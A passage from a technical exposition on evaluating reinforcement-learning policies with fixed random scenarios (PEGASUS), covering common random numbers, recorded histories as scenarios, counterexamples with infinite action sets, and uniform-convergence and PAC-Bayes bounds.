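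| 2 | 0.85, 0.30 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Estimate | | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In scenario 1, the first number is 0.45, which is below 0.6, so a discount triggers a promotion by the competitor. It is above 0.2, so full price does not. On the second day, both policies use 0.70, but in different states. The discounter faces a competitor who is already running a promotion, and 0.70 is low enough for the promotion to continue.

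The true values, calculated from all the probabilities, are 0.536 for always discounting and 0.508 for always charging full price, so the estimates from two scenarios put the policies in the wrong order. Fixing the random numbers makes the estimates repeatable, but their accuracy still depends on the number of scenarios, m.

### Why the proof for trees still works

A scenario encodes a whole trajectory tree. To build the tree, the evaluator would apply g to both actions at every node, using p₁ on the first day, p₂ on the second and so on. The scenario determines all six links of a two-day tree with two numbers. All branches on the same day share one random number, whereas the trees of Kearns and colleagues use a separate draw for each branch.

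The proof still holds because it doesn't use independence between branches. A policy follows only one path through each tree and uses a fresh random number each day, so its return has the same distribution as in an ordinary episode. Reusing one number on two successive days would cause the bias described earlier for the machine that survives each day with probability 1/2. The evaluator draws the m scenarios independently, so each policy's m returns are also independent of one another.

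For an infinite policy class, the proof uses the fact that two policies earn the same return if they choose the same action at every node. This still holds when branches share random numbers, so the pseudo-dimension of the returns is again O(H·d) for a class of VC dimension d.

The result is Theorem 1 of Ng and Jordan. For a POMDP with two actions and a policy class of VC dimension d, all the estimates are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

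m = O(poly(d, Rmax/ε, log(1/δ), 1/(1 − γ))),

where Rmax bounds the reward of a single step and "poly" stands for some polynomial. The theorem leaves the polynomial unspecified, but since the tree proof applies without modification, the explicit bound for trees holds for scenarios as well. The number of states and the complexity of g don't appear in it. Larger finite sets of actions reduce to two by the same conversion as for trees. With infinitely many actions, a simple policy class is no longer enough, and the complexity of g matters too.

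Scenarios avoid the computation needed to build each tree, which grows exponentially with the horizon. The required number of trees was already polynomial in the horizon, although Ng and Jordan present their bounds as polynomial where the earlier ones were exponential.

### Reusing randomness instead of experience

Once a complete tree exists, scoring another policy takes no further simulator calls, because the tree stores the result of every action. A scenario stores only random numbers. To score another policy, the evaluator has to run the simulator again, at a cost of m·H calls. Trees that the evaluator builds only where a search goes lie between the two:

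| | Complete tree | Tree built during the search | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator stores | every simulated result | the results so far | a start state and H random numbers |
| Calls before the first policy (two actions) | 2^(H+1) − 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls for each policy | 0 | at most H | H |

Scenarios need fewer simulator calls than complete trees unless the horizon is short or the search tests very many policies. At a horizon of 20, trees need fewer calls only when the search tests more than about 105,000 policies.

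PEGASUS takes m·H simulator calls per policy, the same as testing each policy on m fresh episodes, but it gives a stronger guarantee. With fresh episodes, each additional policy adds another chance of a misleading average, and a search that never stops is certain to produce one. In PEGASUS, the estimates of all policies are determined once the scenarios are drawn. Theorem 1 bounds the probability that any of these estimates is wrong by more than ε, however many policies the search examines.

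Fixed scenarios also make V̂ a deterministic function of the policy, so we can search for its maximum with standard optimisation methods, including gradient ascent. Suppose that returns have a standard deviation of 0.2 and that we estimate a slope by changing one parameter by 0.01, with 100 episodes before the change and 100 after it. If the episodes are independent, the estimated slope has a standard deviation of about 2.8, enough to hide almost any real slope for returns between 0 and 1. If both sets use the same scenarios, most of that noise usually cancels.

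The slope may still be useless if rewards jump, for example from 0 to 1 at the edge of a goal region. Ng and Jordan suggest smoothing such rewards, or discounting by the exact arrival time instead of the number of whole steps.

### The policy must not see the random numbers

The transformed state includes all the future random numbers, but the policy must choose its action from s alone. Ng and Jordan therefore define the policy for the transformed problem as π′(s, p₁, p₂, …) = π(s).

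In the pricing example, the owner's best policy without knowing the random numbers is to always discount, which is worth 0.536. An owner who could read p₁ and p₂ in advance would discount when no promotion was coming and charge full price whenever that would prevent one. She would earn 0.63 on average. More scenarios wouldn't correct this overestimate, because 0.63 is the true value of a policy that no real owner can carry out. The same overestimate arises if a policy can work out the coming numbers from what it observes, such as the random number generator's seed.

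A randomising policy uses a random number r to choose each action. A scenario can store one r for each step, as a tree does for each node. Unlike the scenario's other random numbers, the current step's r may be visible to the policy when it acts, because r affects the environment only through the action.

It is legitimate to judge policies against decisions made with knowledge of the future. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) computes what an "oracle" that knew all future demand, prices and delivery times would have ordered, and uses those orders only as a benchmark for policies that lack this knowledge. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) goes further and trains policies on decisions that are optimal in hindsight. It acknowledges that hindsight values are too optimistic, and accepts some bias in exchange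 for much less variance.

### A gridworld and a bicycle

Ng and Jordan first tested PEGASUS on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner and receives −1 per step until it reaches the upper right one. It observes only which adjoining squares contain walls, which gives eight possible observations. A policy chooses one of four directions for each observation, so there are 4^8 = 65,536 policies. In 20% of steps, the agent moves in a random direction. With a horizon of 100 steps, a complete trajectory tree would take more than 10^60 simulator calls, while running all the policies through one scenario takes about 6.6 million.

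The researchers tried every policy on the m scenarios and kept the best one. On average over 10,000 repetitions, even small numbers of scenarios produced good policies, and the selected policy's value approached the best in the class as m grew. The finite-class bound requires many more scenarios, about 2,960, to estimate all 65,536 policies within 5% of the range of returns at δ = 0.05.

They then repeated the experiment with a more complicated g. For each state and action, they multiplied p by a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 and kept only the fractional part. The scrambled number is still uniform between 0 and 1, so every policy has the same value as before. The selected policies were still slightly worse.

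Ng and Jordan had predicted this from the complexity of the scrambled function. It can also be explained by how correlated the policies' errors are. In the original version, a p below 0.05 pushes the agent upwards wherever it is and whatever it tries to do, so a lucky scenario tends to help many policies at once. After scrambling, the same p can push one policy towards the goal and another away from it. The policies' errors are then less correlated, and luck contributes more to the highest of 65,536 estimates.

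The second experiment used a bicycle simulator by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, in which a rider has to reach a goal one kilometre away without falling over. The policy controls the handlebar torque and the position of the rider's weight, computing each from a weighted sum of 15 state features. The only randomness is a disturbance to the rider's balance. With 30 scenarios and a horizon of 500 steps, evaluating a policy once takes up to 15,000 simulator calls.

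The researchers trained ten policies and tested each on 50 rides. The policies' median distances ranged from 0.995 to 1.07 km (less than 1 km is possible because the goal has a radius of 10 m), and the longest of the 500 rides was about 1.07 km. Randløv and Alstrøm had reported distances of about 7 km, because their policies often took winding paths. They reported about 1.7 km for their best single trial.

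These results show that 30 scenarios can be enough to find policies that work on other rides, but not how much of the improvement came from fixing the random numbers. Ng and Jordan also used continuous actions instead of the few discrete ones in the earlier work, chose the features by hand and added rewards for progress towards the goal. They report no run with fresh random numbers for comparison. Theorem 1 doesn't cover the bicycle problem, because its set of actions is infinite.

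### Why common random numbers sharpen comparisons

Statisticians had used the same random numbers to compare alternatives long before PEGASUS, under the name of common random numbers. For two policies with returns X and Y on the same scenario,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2·Cov(X, Y).

If two policies' returns each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ) with common random numbers and 2σ² with separate ones. A correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces the variance tenfold. For example, if each return has a standard deviation of 0.2, estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.01 takes 800 episodes per policy with separate random numbers and 80 with common ones.

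Correlation is highest for policies that behave alike, which are also the hardest to rank. *DC-Ada* (2026), which adapts the sensors of robot teams by trial and error, relies on this high correlation when it compares a policy with a slightly altered version of itself. In the pricing example, the two policies respond quite differently to the same random numbers, so their correlation is only about 0.39, and common random numbers reduce the variance of the difference by 39%.

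*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) measures the effect in a simulated population of mothers, some of whom receive treatment to prevent heavy bleeding after childbirth. It compares treating 10% of women and treating 90% with treating none. Common random numbers reduced the number of simulations needed for the same precision by a factor of 38 in one comparison and 3 in the other. The correlation between treated and untreated runs was weaker at 90% coverage, where the treatment changes more of the outcomes.

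Common random numbers make comparisons worse when the two policies' results are negatively correlated. This happens in an example that Sinclair and colleagues use to argue for paired comparisons. A sailor chooses between two routes before knowing the wind. With an east wind (probability 0.49), the first route takes 100 units of time and the second takes 1. With a west wind, they take 50 and 51. Sinclair and colleagues describe the routes' durations as typically positively correlated, but here the wind that slows one route speeds up the other, and the correlation is −1. Comparing the routes in the same wind instead of independently drawn winds doubles the variance of the difference, from about 1,250 to 2,500.

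The uniform convergence bounds do not account for correlation, whether positive or negative, so selection among similar policies is often more reliable than the 2ε guarantee implies.

Sharing random numbers helps only across different policies. Repeated runs of one policy on the same numbers add little information about its value. If the environment's noise accounts for a fraction λ of the variance in returns, G runs with the same noise are as informative as G/(1 + (G − 1)λ) independent runs (Sakib, 2026, *Luck Is Not Skill*). With λ = 0.9, eight runs are as informative as about 1.1 independent runs.

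Sharper comparisons also do not always lead to better training. Sakib trained a two-billion-parameter language-model agent to handle simulated customer requests, rewarding each attempt by how it compared with other attempts at the same request. When all attempts at a request had the same random tool failures, the final success rate was 5.1 percentage points higher on average over three training runs, but the result did not meet the main criterion Sakib had preregistered. In a small artificial problem, sharing the noise reduced the variance of reward differences by 9% but more than doubled the variance of the gradient.

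### The same seed is not the same scenario

Many programmers try to obtain common random numbers by starting every simulation from the same seed. The generator produces the same sequence each time, but different policies may use the same number for different purposes. If a discount brings one extra customer into the shop, and the program draws a random number to decide what she buys, every later event receives the number that would otherwise have gone to the event after it.

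Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, illustrate the problem with a vaccine that has no effect. The program still draws a random number for each vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine works. These extra draws shift all the later ones, so the simulated epidemic takes a different course from the one without a vaccine. They avoid this by computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "person i meets person j on day t". The same event then receives the same number in every run with that seed, whatever happened before it.

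PEGASUS gives each step its own p, so two policies are always aligned at the start of a step. But if p is a list, they can fall out of alignment within the step. Misalignment doesn't bias the estimate for either policy. As Buffalo and colleagues point out, a simulation of a single intervention remains valid, and misalignment harms only comparisons between interventions. The union bound also still holds for a finite class of policies. However, the policies' estimates lose much of the correlation that makes comparisons precise, as they did in the scrambled gridworld.

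### Recorded histories as scenarios

In some problems, the scenarios can come from real data. Since the shop owner's orders don't affect demand, we can use a record of past demand to score any ordering policy, whichever policy the owner was using at the time, without a model of the customers. Suppose demand was 0.4 one day and 0.9 the next, and each unit left over costs 0.2 and each unit short costs 1. A base-stock level of 0.5 would have cost 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42, and a level of 0.8 would have cost 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18.

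Sinclair and colleagues call such a problem an MDP with exogenous inputs, or Exo-MDP. Its state has an exogenous part, such as demand, which evolves independently of the agent's actions, and an endogenous part, such as stock, which depends on both demand and those actions. The rules for updating the stock and calculating the reward are known, so only the distribution of the exogenous inputs is unknown. Their main application is a cloud provider that assigns virtual machines to servers. To a first approximation, placing one machine does not affect what customers request next.

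Any problem takes this form once its simulator has been written as g, because a policy can't influence the random numbers. Outside a simulator, those numbers usually can't be observed. Suppose the owner charged full price yesterday and her competitor ran no promotion. In the pricing table, this means p was above 0.2. She can't determine from her records whether p was also above 0.6, so she can't know what a discount would have done. A history can be used to score every policy only if it includes the exogenous inputs, as a full record of demand does.

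Madeka and colleagues used this idea at Amazon to turn sales history into a simulator for ordering policies. Each product's history of demand, prices, costs and delivery times serves as one scenario. Their Theorem 2 is the finite-class bound with products in place of episodes. For n policies and N products, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every estimate is within

T·(Rmax − Rmin)·√(ln(2n/δ)/(2N))

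of the true value, where T is the number of periods and rewards per period lie between Rmin and Rmax. For 1,000 policies and an error of 5% of the range of returns, this requires the familiar 2,120 scenarios, each of them now a product. The proof assumes that products are independent of one another. That is doubtful for a retailer, since a holiday or a recession affects many products at once, and 2,120 products that rise and fall together contain less information than the bound assumes.

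Xie and colleagues also assume independent histories, but they let the days within a history depend on each other in any way. A history might cover one of several similar products, one year of a single product, or the life cycle of one past issue of a magazine. Their bound on the expected error for base-stock policies grows in proportion to L + 1 when orders take L days to arrive and carry no fixed charge.

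If demand on different days is independent, the owner can create more histories from the same records by recombining them, taking the first day from one history, the second from another and so on. Twenty histories of ten days give 20^10 combinations, or about ten trillion. Xie and colleagues compared recombination with replaying whole histories in simulations. A modest number of whole histories did about as well as recombination when demand was close to independent, and better when it was strongly dependent over time, because recombination destroys the dependence between days.

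Recorded inputs can also guide decisions while new data are still arriving. An agent in an ordinary reinforcement learning problem has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what they do, but in an Exo-MDP it can use each new history to work out how every policy would have done. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) analyses an agent that estimates the behaviour of the exogenous inputs from past episodes and then acts as if the estimates were correct, without deliberate exploration. The bound on its total loss relative to the best policy doesn't depend on the number of endogenous states or actions.

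### What a sales record leaves out

Shops record sales, which equal demand only while there is stock. If a shop had 20 units and sold all of them, demand may have been 20 or 50. Replaying the sales figures as demand would make large orders look wasteful, because the figures leave out customers who came after stock ran out under the old policy.

Madeka and colleagues estimate the sales missed while a product is out of stock from visits to its web page, which continue during that time. If 50 people viewed the page, and a tenth of visitors normally buy, they add five units to recorded sales. Their Theorem 3 shows that if the forecast of the missing data has an average error of ε_sup (measured as a distance between probability distributions), the bound grows by ε_sup times the range of returns. With ε_sup = 0.03, the bound can never fall below 3% of the range, however many products the retailer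 has.

The method also depends on the inputs being exogenous. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) states that Amazon's approach assumes the retailer's actions don't affect demand, delivery times or the economics of each product. Madeka and colleagues mention that unit costs may depend on the size of the order. If they do, a history of small orders shows the wrong costs for a policy that places large ones. The rules that update the stock can also be inexact. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) replays recorded demand, prices and delivery times in the same way, but describes these rules as an approximation of the real process. Errors in them affect every history, so they don't average out as the number of histories grows.

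## When does a simple policy class still get wrong estimates?

The bounds for trees and scenarios allow any environment, however complex, but they assume a finite set of actions. An owner who can order any amount of stock and a cyclist who can apply any torque to the handlebars both have infinitely many actions. Ng and Jordan show that the estimates can then be badly wrong even if each policy in the class always takes its own fixed action. Whether this happens depends on how the programmer wrote the simulator.

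### A coin toss with infinitely many actions

The counterexample in Theorem 2 has a single random event. From the start state, the system moves to a good state (reward 1) or a bad state (reward −1), each with probability 1/2, and the episode ends. The agent has an infinite list of actions a₁, a₂, …, none of which affects these probabilities. For each action, the class contains one policy that always takes it. Every policy therefore has a value of 0.

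The simulator turns a random number p between 0 and 1 into an outcome, and it may do so differently for each action. There are countably many sets that consist of finitely many intervals with rational endpoints and have total length 1/2, such as [1/3, 5/6] and [0, 1/4] ∪ [1/2, 3/4], so we can number them U₁, U₂, and so on. Under action aᵢ, the simulator returns the bad state if p lies in Uᵢ and the good state otherwise. Since every Uᵢ has length 1/2, the simulator gives the right probabilities for every action.

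Now suppose the evaluator draws three scenarios, with p = 0.12, 0.47 and 0.81. The set [0.15, 0.45] ∪ [0.5, 0.7] has length 1/2 and contains none of the three numbers. The policy that always takes the corresponding action earns 1 in all three scenarios, so its estimate is 1. Drawing more scenarios doesn't help, because tiny intervals around the drawn numbers can always have a total length below 1/2, so some set of length 1/2 avoids them all. Another set of length 1/2 contains them all, and the policy for that action gets an estimate of −1.

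The failure disappears with a different simulator for the same problem, one that outputs the bad state when p ≤ 0.5, whatever the action. In each scenario, all policies then have the same return, so estimating one of them is enough. With about 740 scenarios, every estimate is within 0.1 of zero with 95% probability.

The failure can occur even with an ordinary simulator. If the evaluator drew separate random numbers for each action, any given action would reach the good state in all m scenarios with probability 2^−m, and among infinitely many independent actions some would do so. The simpler simulator succeeds because, in each scenario, either all the policies reach the good state or none do.

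Jain and Varaiya (2004), in *Simulation-based uniform value function estimates of discounted and average-reward MDPs*, bound the number of independent simulation runs needed in terms of the VC dimension or pseudo-dimension of the policy class. The 2006 journal version adds a counterexample showing that uniform convergence can depend on the simulation method. A bound for a policy class with infinitely many actions therefore has to be stated for a particular simulator.

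A real computer can represent only finitely many actions. If an action is a 64-bit number, the class has at most 2^64 constant policies, and the finite-class bound requires about 9,600 scenarios for an error of 5% of the range of returns. Ng and Jordan note that for a finite class the harm from a complicated simulator is at most of order √(log n/m), where n is the number of policies and m is the number of scenarios. This can still be large when there are few scenarios. For example, with a million actions, each assigned a random half of the values of p, the highest of the million estimates from 100 scenarios will be about 0.5, instead of the true value of 0.

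### Why a second step can make a class more complex

The proof for two actions counts the ways in which a class can assign actions to the nodes of a tree, whatever the simulator does with those actions. That count is unavailable when there are infinitely many actions, so the analysis has to consider the policy and the simulator together. Define

f_π(s, p) = g(s, π(s), p),

which is the next state when policy π acts in state s and the random number is p. After two steps, the state is f_π(f_π(s, p₁), p₂), and after H steps the function is nested H times. In Theorem 2, the class of functions f_π is already too complex after one step. Bartlett and Tewari give examples in which the one-step functions look simple and the trouble starts at the second step.

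In the first example, only the start state is random. States are numbers from −1 to 1, and the reward is the current state. The next state is the current state plus the action, clipped to the same range. The agent can get from any state to any other in one action, so we can describe a policy by the function f that maps the current state to the next one.

The class has one policy f_T for each finite set T of positive numbers below 1. From a negative state the policy moves to −1, and from 0 it stays at 0. From a positive state x it moves to

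f_T(x) = −min(w, distance from x to the nearest point of T),

where w is a small number ε₁ divided by the number of points in T. The graph of this function lies just below zero and has a narrow spike at each point of T, with the tip touching zero. For T = {0.3, 0.6} and w = 0.05, three episodes with discount factor 0.9 go as follows:

| Start | After one step | After two steps and from then on | Discounted return |
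|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.31 | −0.01 | −1 | −7.80 |
| 0.50 | −0.05 | −1 | −7.65 |

After one step from any positive start, the policies in the class are nearly indistinguishable, differing by at most ε₁. The spikes also get smaller as their number grows, so each function's total variation stays bounded. The one-step functions therefore have finite fat-shattering dimension at every margin, and estimates of one-step rewards are accurate for the whole class. The second step magnifies a difference of 0.01 into a difference of 1, so the two-step functions indicate exactly whether the start state belongs to T. Since T can be any finite set, they shatter every finite set of start states by a wide margin.

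Suppose the evaluator draws a thousand start states uniformly between 0 and 1. The policy whose spikes sit on those thousand points appears to stay at 0 forever. A new start state will almost certainly miss every spike, and the policy will then lose 1 per step from the second step on. Its estimated return is therefore too high by about γ²/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, the error is 8.1, while returns can only lie between −10 and 10.

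With evenly spread start states, all the policies are about equally bad, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. It matters when the start states come from a large but finite set. Suppose there are a million equally likely start states, and the evaluator doesn't know which states they are. A policy with a spike at each of them never fails. An evaluator who has seen 1,000 of them can place spikes there but has practically no chance of guessing the rest, so the chosen policy fails from 99.9% of starts.

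Bartlett and Tewari prove that for every method of choosing a policy from observed start states, and every sample size, there are distributions of start states for which the expected shortfall from the best policy is at least γ²/(1 − γ) − 2ε₁, or arbitrarily close to that figure. This result is stronger than Theorem 2 of Ng and Jordan, which concerns the estimates from one simulator, because it holds even if the evaluator knows the dynamics and rewards completely. Finite precision helps little. If start states are 32-bit numbers, the class has about 2^(4.3 billion) policies, and the finite-class bound requires some 600 billion scenarios for an error of 5%.

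The spiked functions have infinite pseudo-dimension because a spike's tip reaches zero and everything else stays below it. The second example has a one-step pseudo-dimension of 1. Each finite set T has its own code number. From a start x between 0 and 1, the policy first moves to a negative state whose binary digits alternate between those of x and those of the code number. It then separates the digits, uses the code number to look up T, and moves to 1 if x is in T and to 0 otherwise. For positive starts, changing T changes the one-step function by a constant, and functions that differ only by a constant can't shatter two points. After two steps, the class again distinguishes arbitrary finite sets. The loss is at least γ²/(1 − γ) − ε₂, where ε₂ can be arbitrarily small.

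Bartlett and Tewari admit that the second example is more contrived. No engineer would store a lookup table in the digits of a robot's position. The first example, however, needs only a threshold that turns a tiny difference into a lasting one, as when a bicycle tilts slightly too far and falls.

### Dynamics that don't magnify differences too quickly

The stock-ordering shop has infinitely many actions, but a base-stock class has pseudo-dimension at most 2 over any number of days. If today's stock is x and the target level is S, the next morning's stock before ordering is max(x, S) minus demand, which is S minus demand unless x is above S. Changing x by 0.01 changes the result by at most 0.01, so small differences in stock do not grow from day to day.

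Theorem 3 of Ng and Jordan turns this property into a general condition. A function is Lipschitz with constant B if moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most B times that distance. The theorem assumes that the state is a list of d_S numbers between 0 and 1, and that each step uses d_P random numbers. For each coordinate of the state, the one-step functions must have pseudo-dimension at most d and be Lipschitz with constant B. The reward must be Lipschitz too, with constant B_R. The required number of scenarios is then polynomial in

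d, Rmax/ε, log(1/δ), 1/(1 − γ), log B, log(B_R/Rmax), d_S and d_P.

The proof treats the reward at each time step separately. It replaces the infinite class of one-step functions with a finite set of representatives, much as the rounding argument replaced all base-stock levels with fifty. If a representative is slightly wrong on the first step, the error can grow by a factor of B on each later step. With B = 2 and 29 later steps, the error can grow by a factor of about 540 million, so the representatives must be about 540 million times closer together than for a single step.

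For a class of bounded pseudo-dimension, the number of representatives grows only polynomially with the required precision. The sample size depends on the logarithm of that number, and the natural logarithm of 540 million is about 20. This is why B enters the theorem through log B. The bound is still loose, since multiplying out the steps of the proof gives a number of scenarios that grows roughly as H⁴. Ng and Jordan say they did not seriously try to tighten the polynomial factors.

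The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Even the well-behaved simulator for the coin toss violates it, because the next state jumps as p passes 0.5. Ng and Jordan mention that some jumps in the reward, such as a reward of 1 whenever a coordinate exceeds 0.5, can be allowed if no policy concentrates its states too heavily near the jump. One can then bound the reward above and below by continuous functions and apply the theorem to both. Bartlett and Tewari point out that the condition can also fail in a more ordinary case, a linear system with random disturbances, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action. If policies can respond arbitrarily strongly to the state, no single B covers the whole class.

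### Programs with a bounded number of operations

The other condition limits the amount of computation instead of requiring smoothness. Ng and Jordan mention it in a remark, and Bartlett and Tewari work it out in their Theorem 1. Suppose a policy has d real-valued parameters, and separate programs compute its actions, the next state and the reward. Each program may use random numbers, the four arithmetic operations and comparisons such as x < y, and must finish within τ operations. The functions these programs compute can have jumps, because a program can branch after a comparison.

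The first step in the proof is to bound the number of operations needed to compute a whole return. An episode of H steps takes at most 2τH operations for actions and transitions, τ(H + 1) for rewards, and 2H to discount and sum the rewards, for a total of at most 6τH.

The next step uses a theorem by Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum. For fixed random numbers, each comparison in the program asks whether some formula in the d parameters is positive. The boundaries of these formulas divide the space of parameter settings into regions, and all settings in a region give the same answers. A program with t operations can have on the order of 2^t branches, but as with the nodes of a trajectory tree, only the logarithm of that number matters. The pseudo-dimension of the returns is therefore at most

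4d(6τH + 3).

Uniform convergence follows from the standard bound for pseudo-dimension, and with it the 2ε + ε′ guarantee for the selected policy.

The spiked policies fail this condition because T can have any number of points. If the class allowed at most k spikes, a policy would have k parameters and a program could find the nearest spike in a number of operations proportional to k. Theorem 1 would then apply, and with enough scenarios we could tell which policies work on new start states. The policies with hidden code numbers fail it because no fixed number of operations can read all the digits of an arbitrary real number.

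Bartlett and Tewari describe the number of scenarios as independent of the dimension of the state space, but it can still depend on that dimension through τ. For a linear system with d_S state variables and d_A action variables, they count 2(d_S² + d_S·d_A + d_S) operations per step, or 22,200 with 100 state variables and 10 action variables.

### Long-run averages

Both theorems assume discounting, but in some problems the objective is the long-run average reward per step. Jain and Varaiya extend their uniform convergence results to this case, as well as to partially observed problems and games with several agents.

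A fixed horizon is harder to justify for long-run averages. Suppose a machine alternates between working (reward 1) and broken (reward 0), and switches with probability q each day. Its long-run average reward is 1/2 for every q above zero. If q is 0.001 and the machine starts out working, the expected average over the first 100 days is about 0.95. Simulating more 100-day episodes brings the estimate closer to 0.95, not 1/2. If the class contains policies with arbitrarily small q, no horizon is long enough for all of them.

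One therefore needs a limit on the mixing time, roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the process. Ng and Jordan say their method extends to average rewards if the mixing time replaces the discounted horizon. *Batch Policy Learning in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020), which covers learning from recorded data, imposes the same kind of limit and a Lipschitz condition on how policies vary with their parameters.

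### The size of the bounds

Bartlett and Tewari derive an explicit number of scenarios. With rewards between 0 and R, all estimates are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

m > 256R²/((1 − γ)²ε²) · [ln(8/δ) + 8d(6τH + 3)·ln(64eR/((1 − γ)ε))].

If R = 1 and γ = 0.9, returns lie between 0 and 10. Allowing an error of ε = 1, with half reserved for the cut-off, gives a horizon of 29 steps. With ten parameters and 100 operations per program, the pseudo-dimension is at most 696,120. The factor in front of the brackets is 25,600 and the last logarithm is about 7.5, so with δ = 0.05 the bound is about 2.7 × 10^11 scenarios. Scoring one policy on all of them would take nearly eight trillion simulated steps.

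Both d and τ are larger for a neural network with a million parameters. In a standard fully connected network, each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition per decision, so τ is about two million. The same formula then gives 5.3 × 10^20 scenarios. At a billion simulated steps per second, scoring one network on that many scenarios would take almost 500,000 years.

Other arguments from earlier in the theory give very different figures for the same network and the same accuracy:

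| Argument | Assumptions | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 of Bartlett and Tewari | real-valued parameters, two million operations per step | 5 × 10^20 |
| Tree argument with the network's VC dimension | two actions, five layers | about 10^15, if the unstated constant in the VC dimension is 1 |
| Finite-class bound | each parameter stored in 32 bits | 4.4 × 10^9 |

The finite-class bound in the last row uses the fact that a million 32-bit parameters have only 2^(32 million) possible settings. It holds regardless of the simulator's smoothness or running time. For ten parameters, it requires about 45,000 scenarios, while Theorem 1 requires 270 billion. The theorem covers parameters of unlimited precision, and its proof uses loose constants. The finite-class bound is therefore a better starting point for calculating how many scenarios a program on an actual computer needs.

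Even 4.4 billion scenarios per policy is far too many for a search that tries thousands of networks. In practice, researchers use far fewer. Ng and Jordan, for example, used 30 scenarios to train bicycle policies with 30 weights each. The bounds give no guarantee at that sample size because they have to hold for the worst policy in the class and the worst distribution of scenarios, but this doesn't mean that such a search will fail.

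### Why shrinking the class may not be enough

Counting only the networks that training produces might leave a much simpler class, since most of the 2^(32 million) settings would never come out of a training run. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that this remedy can fail even when the trained network does well on new data.

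Their argument concerns classification, a one-step decision problem in which the agent sees an example, chooses a label and earns 1 if the label is correct. In a simplified version of their linear example, each input has a part that reveals the label and 10,000 further coordinates of random noise. The learner multiplies each of 100 training examples by its label (+1 or −1) and adds the results to get its weights. An example's score is its label times the weighted sum of its coordinates, so a positive score means a correct answer.

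We can scale the inputs so that the informative part adds 1 to every score. The weights also contain the noise of each training example, which adds 2 to that example's own score. Noise from other training examples is nearly unrelated to an example's own noise, so it shifts the score by only about 0.2 in either direction. Training examples therefore score about 3, and new examples score about 1. Both scores are positive, so the classifier makes almost no mistakes on new data.

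If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the informative part and the labels, the scores become about 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The noise is symmetric, so this altered batch is exactly as probable as the original. A two-sided uniform bound has to cover typical classifiers on typical batches, including this classifier on this batch. The classifier's true accuracy is almost 100% and its accuracy on the batch is 0%, so the bound must allow for a gap of almost 1 between the two, which makes it useless. Removing classifiers that training never produces doesn't help, because training produced this one.

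Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a neural network trained to tell two concentric spheres apart. They also measured the sizes of trained weights that appear in several published bounds, and found that these can grow fast enough with the number of training examples to make the bounds worse.

Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy replied in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020) that one can apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned classifier. In the example above, the substitute could be the same classifier with the noise weights set to zero. It belongs to a very simple class, so its estimated accuracy is reliable, and it behaves almost identically to the learned classifier on new examples. One must then bound the difference between the two classifiers, which requires knowing which part of the trained network is noise. The noise is easy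 to identify in a constructed example but hard to identify in a robot controller.

Another reply, *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020), considers only predictors that make no errors on the given batch. The troublesome classifier gets every example in the altered batch wrong, so it is excluded from the comparison on that batch. The paper uses this restriction to explain why a method for linear regression succeeds. The restriction is less useful for policy search in a random environment, where even the best policy rarely earns the maximum return in every scenario.

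Both sides accept that a uniform bound is valid when its conditions hold, but they disagree about whether such bounds explain why large networks often do well with far less data than the bounds require.

### Margins that depend on the policy

A uniform bound gives every policy in the class the same margin of error. Some other guarantees also cover all policies at once, but give narrower margins to policies that are simple by a definition fixed in advance.

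Compression bounds measure simplicity by the length of a description. Before drawing any scenarios, the evaluator chooses a code in which no policy's description is the beginning of another's. A policy described in b bits then gets a share 2^−b of the allowed failure probability δ, and these shares add up to at most δ. With returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give every policy the margin

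√((b·ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2m)).

With 100,000 scenarios and δ = 0.05, a policy gets a margin of 0.05 or less if its description takes at most 716 bits, about the size of 22 32-bit parameters. A network with a million parameters also qualifies if it compresses to 716 bits after training. The evaluator must then score the compressed version or show that compression hardly changes the policy's returns. In a sequential problem, one altered action can change the rest of the episode, so a small error in the weights can cause a large error in the return.

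PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to random choices among policies. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The evaluator fixes a probability distribution P over policies before drawing the scenarios. After training, the agent draws a policy from a distribution Q, which may depend on the scenarios in any way. In one standard form, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average value under Q is no lower than the estimated one minus

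√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m)),

for all Q at once. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. If P gives equal weight to n policies and Q always picks one of them, it equals ln n, which brings back the finite-class bound apart from a small term.

For neural networks, both distributions often consist of a fixed set of weights, the centre, plus normally distributed noise. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ in both, the divergence is the squared distance between the centres divided by 2σ², regardless of the number of parameters. With 100,000 scenarios and a margin of 0.05, the divergence can be at most about 490, so training can move the centre by up to about 31σ. In a network with a million weights, that is an average of about 0.03σ per weight. The bound is therefore useful only if the network performs well despite noise much larger than the typical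 change to a weight during training.

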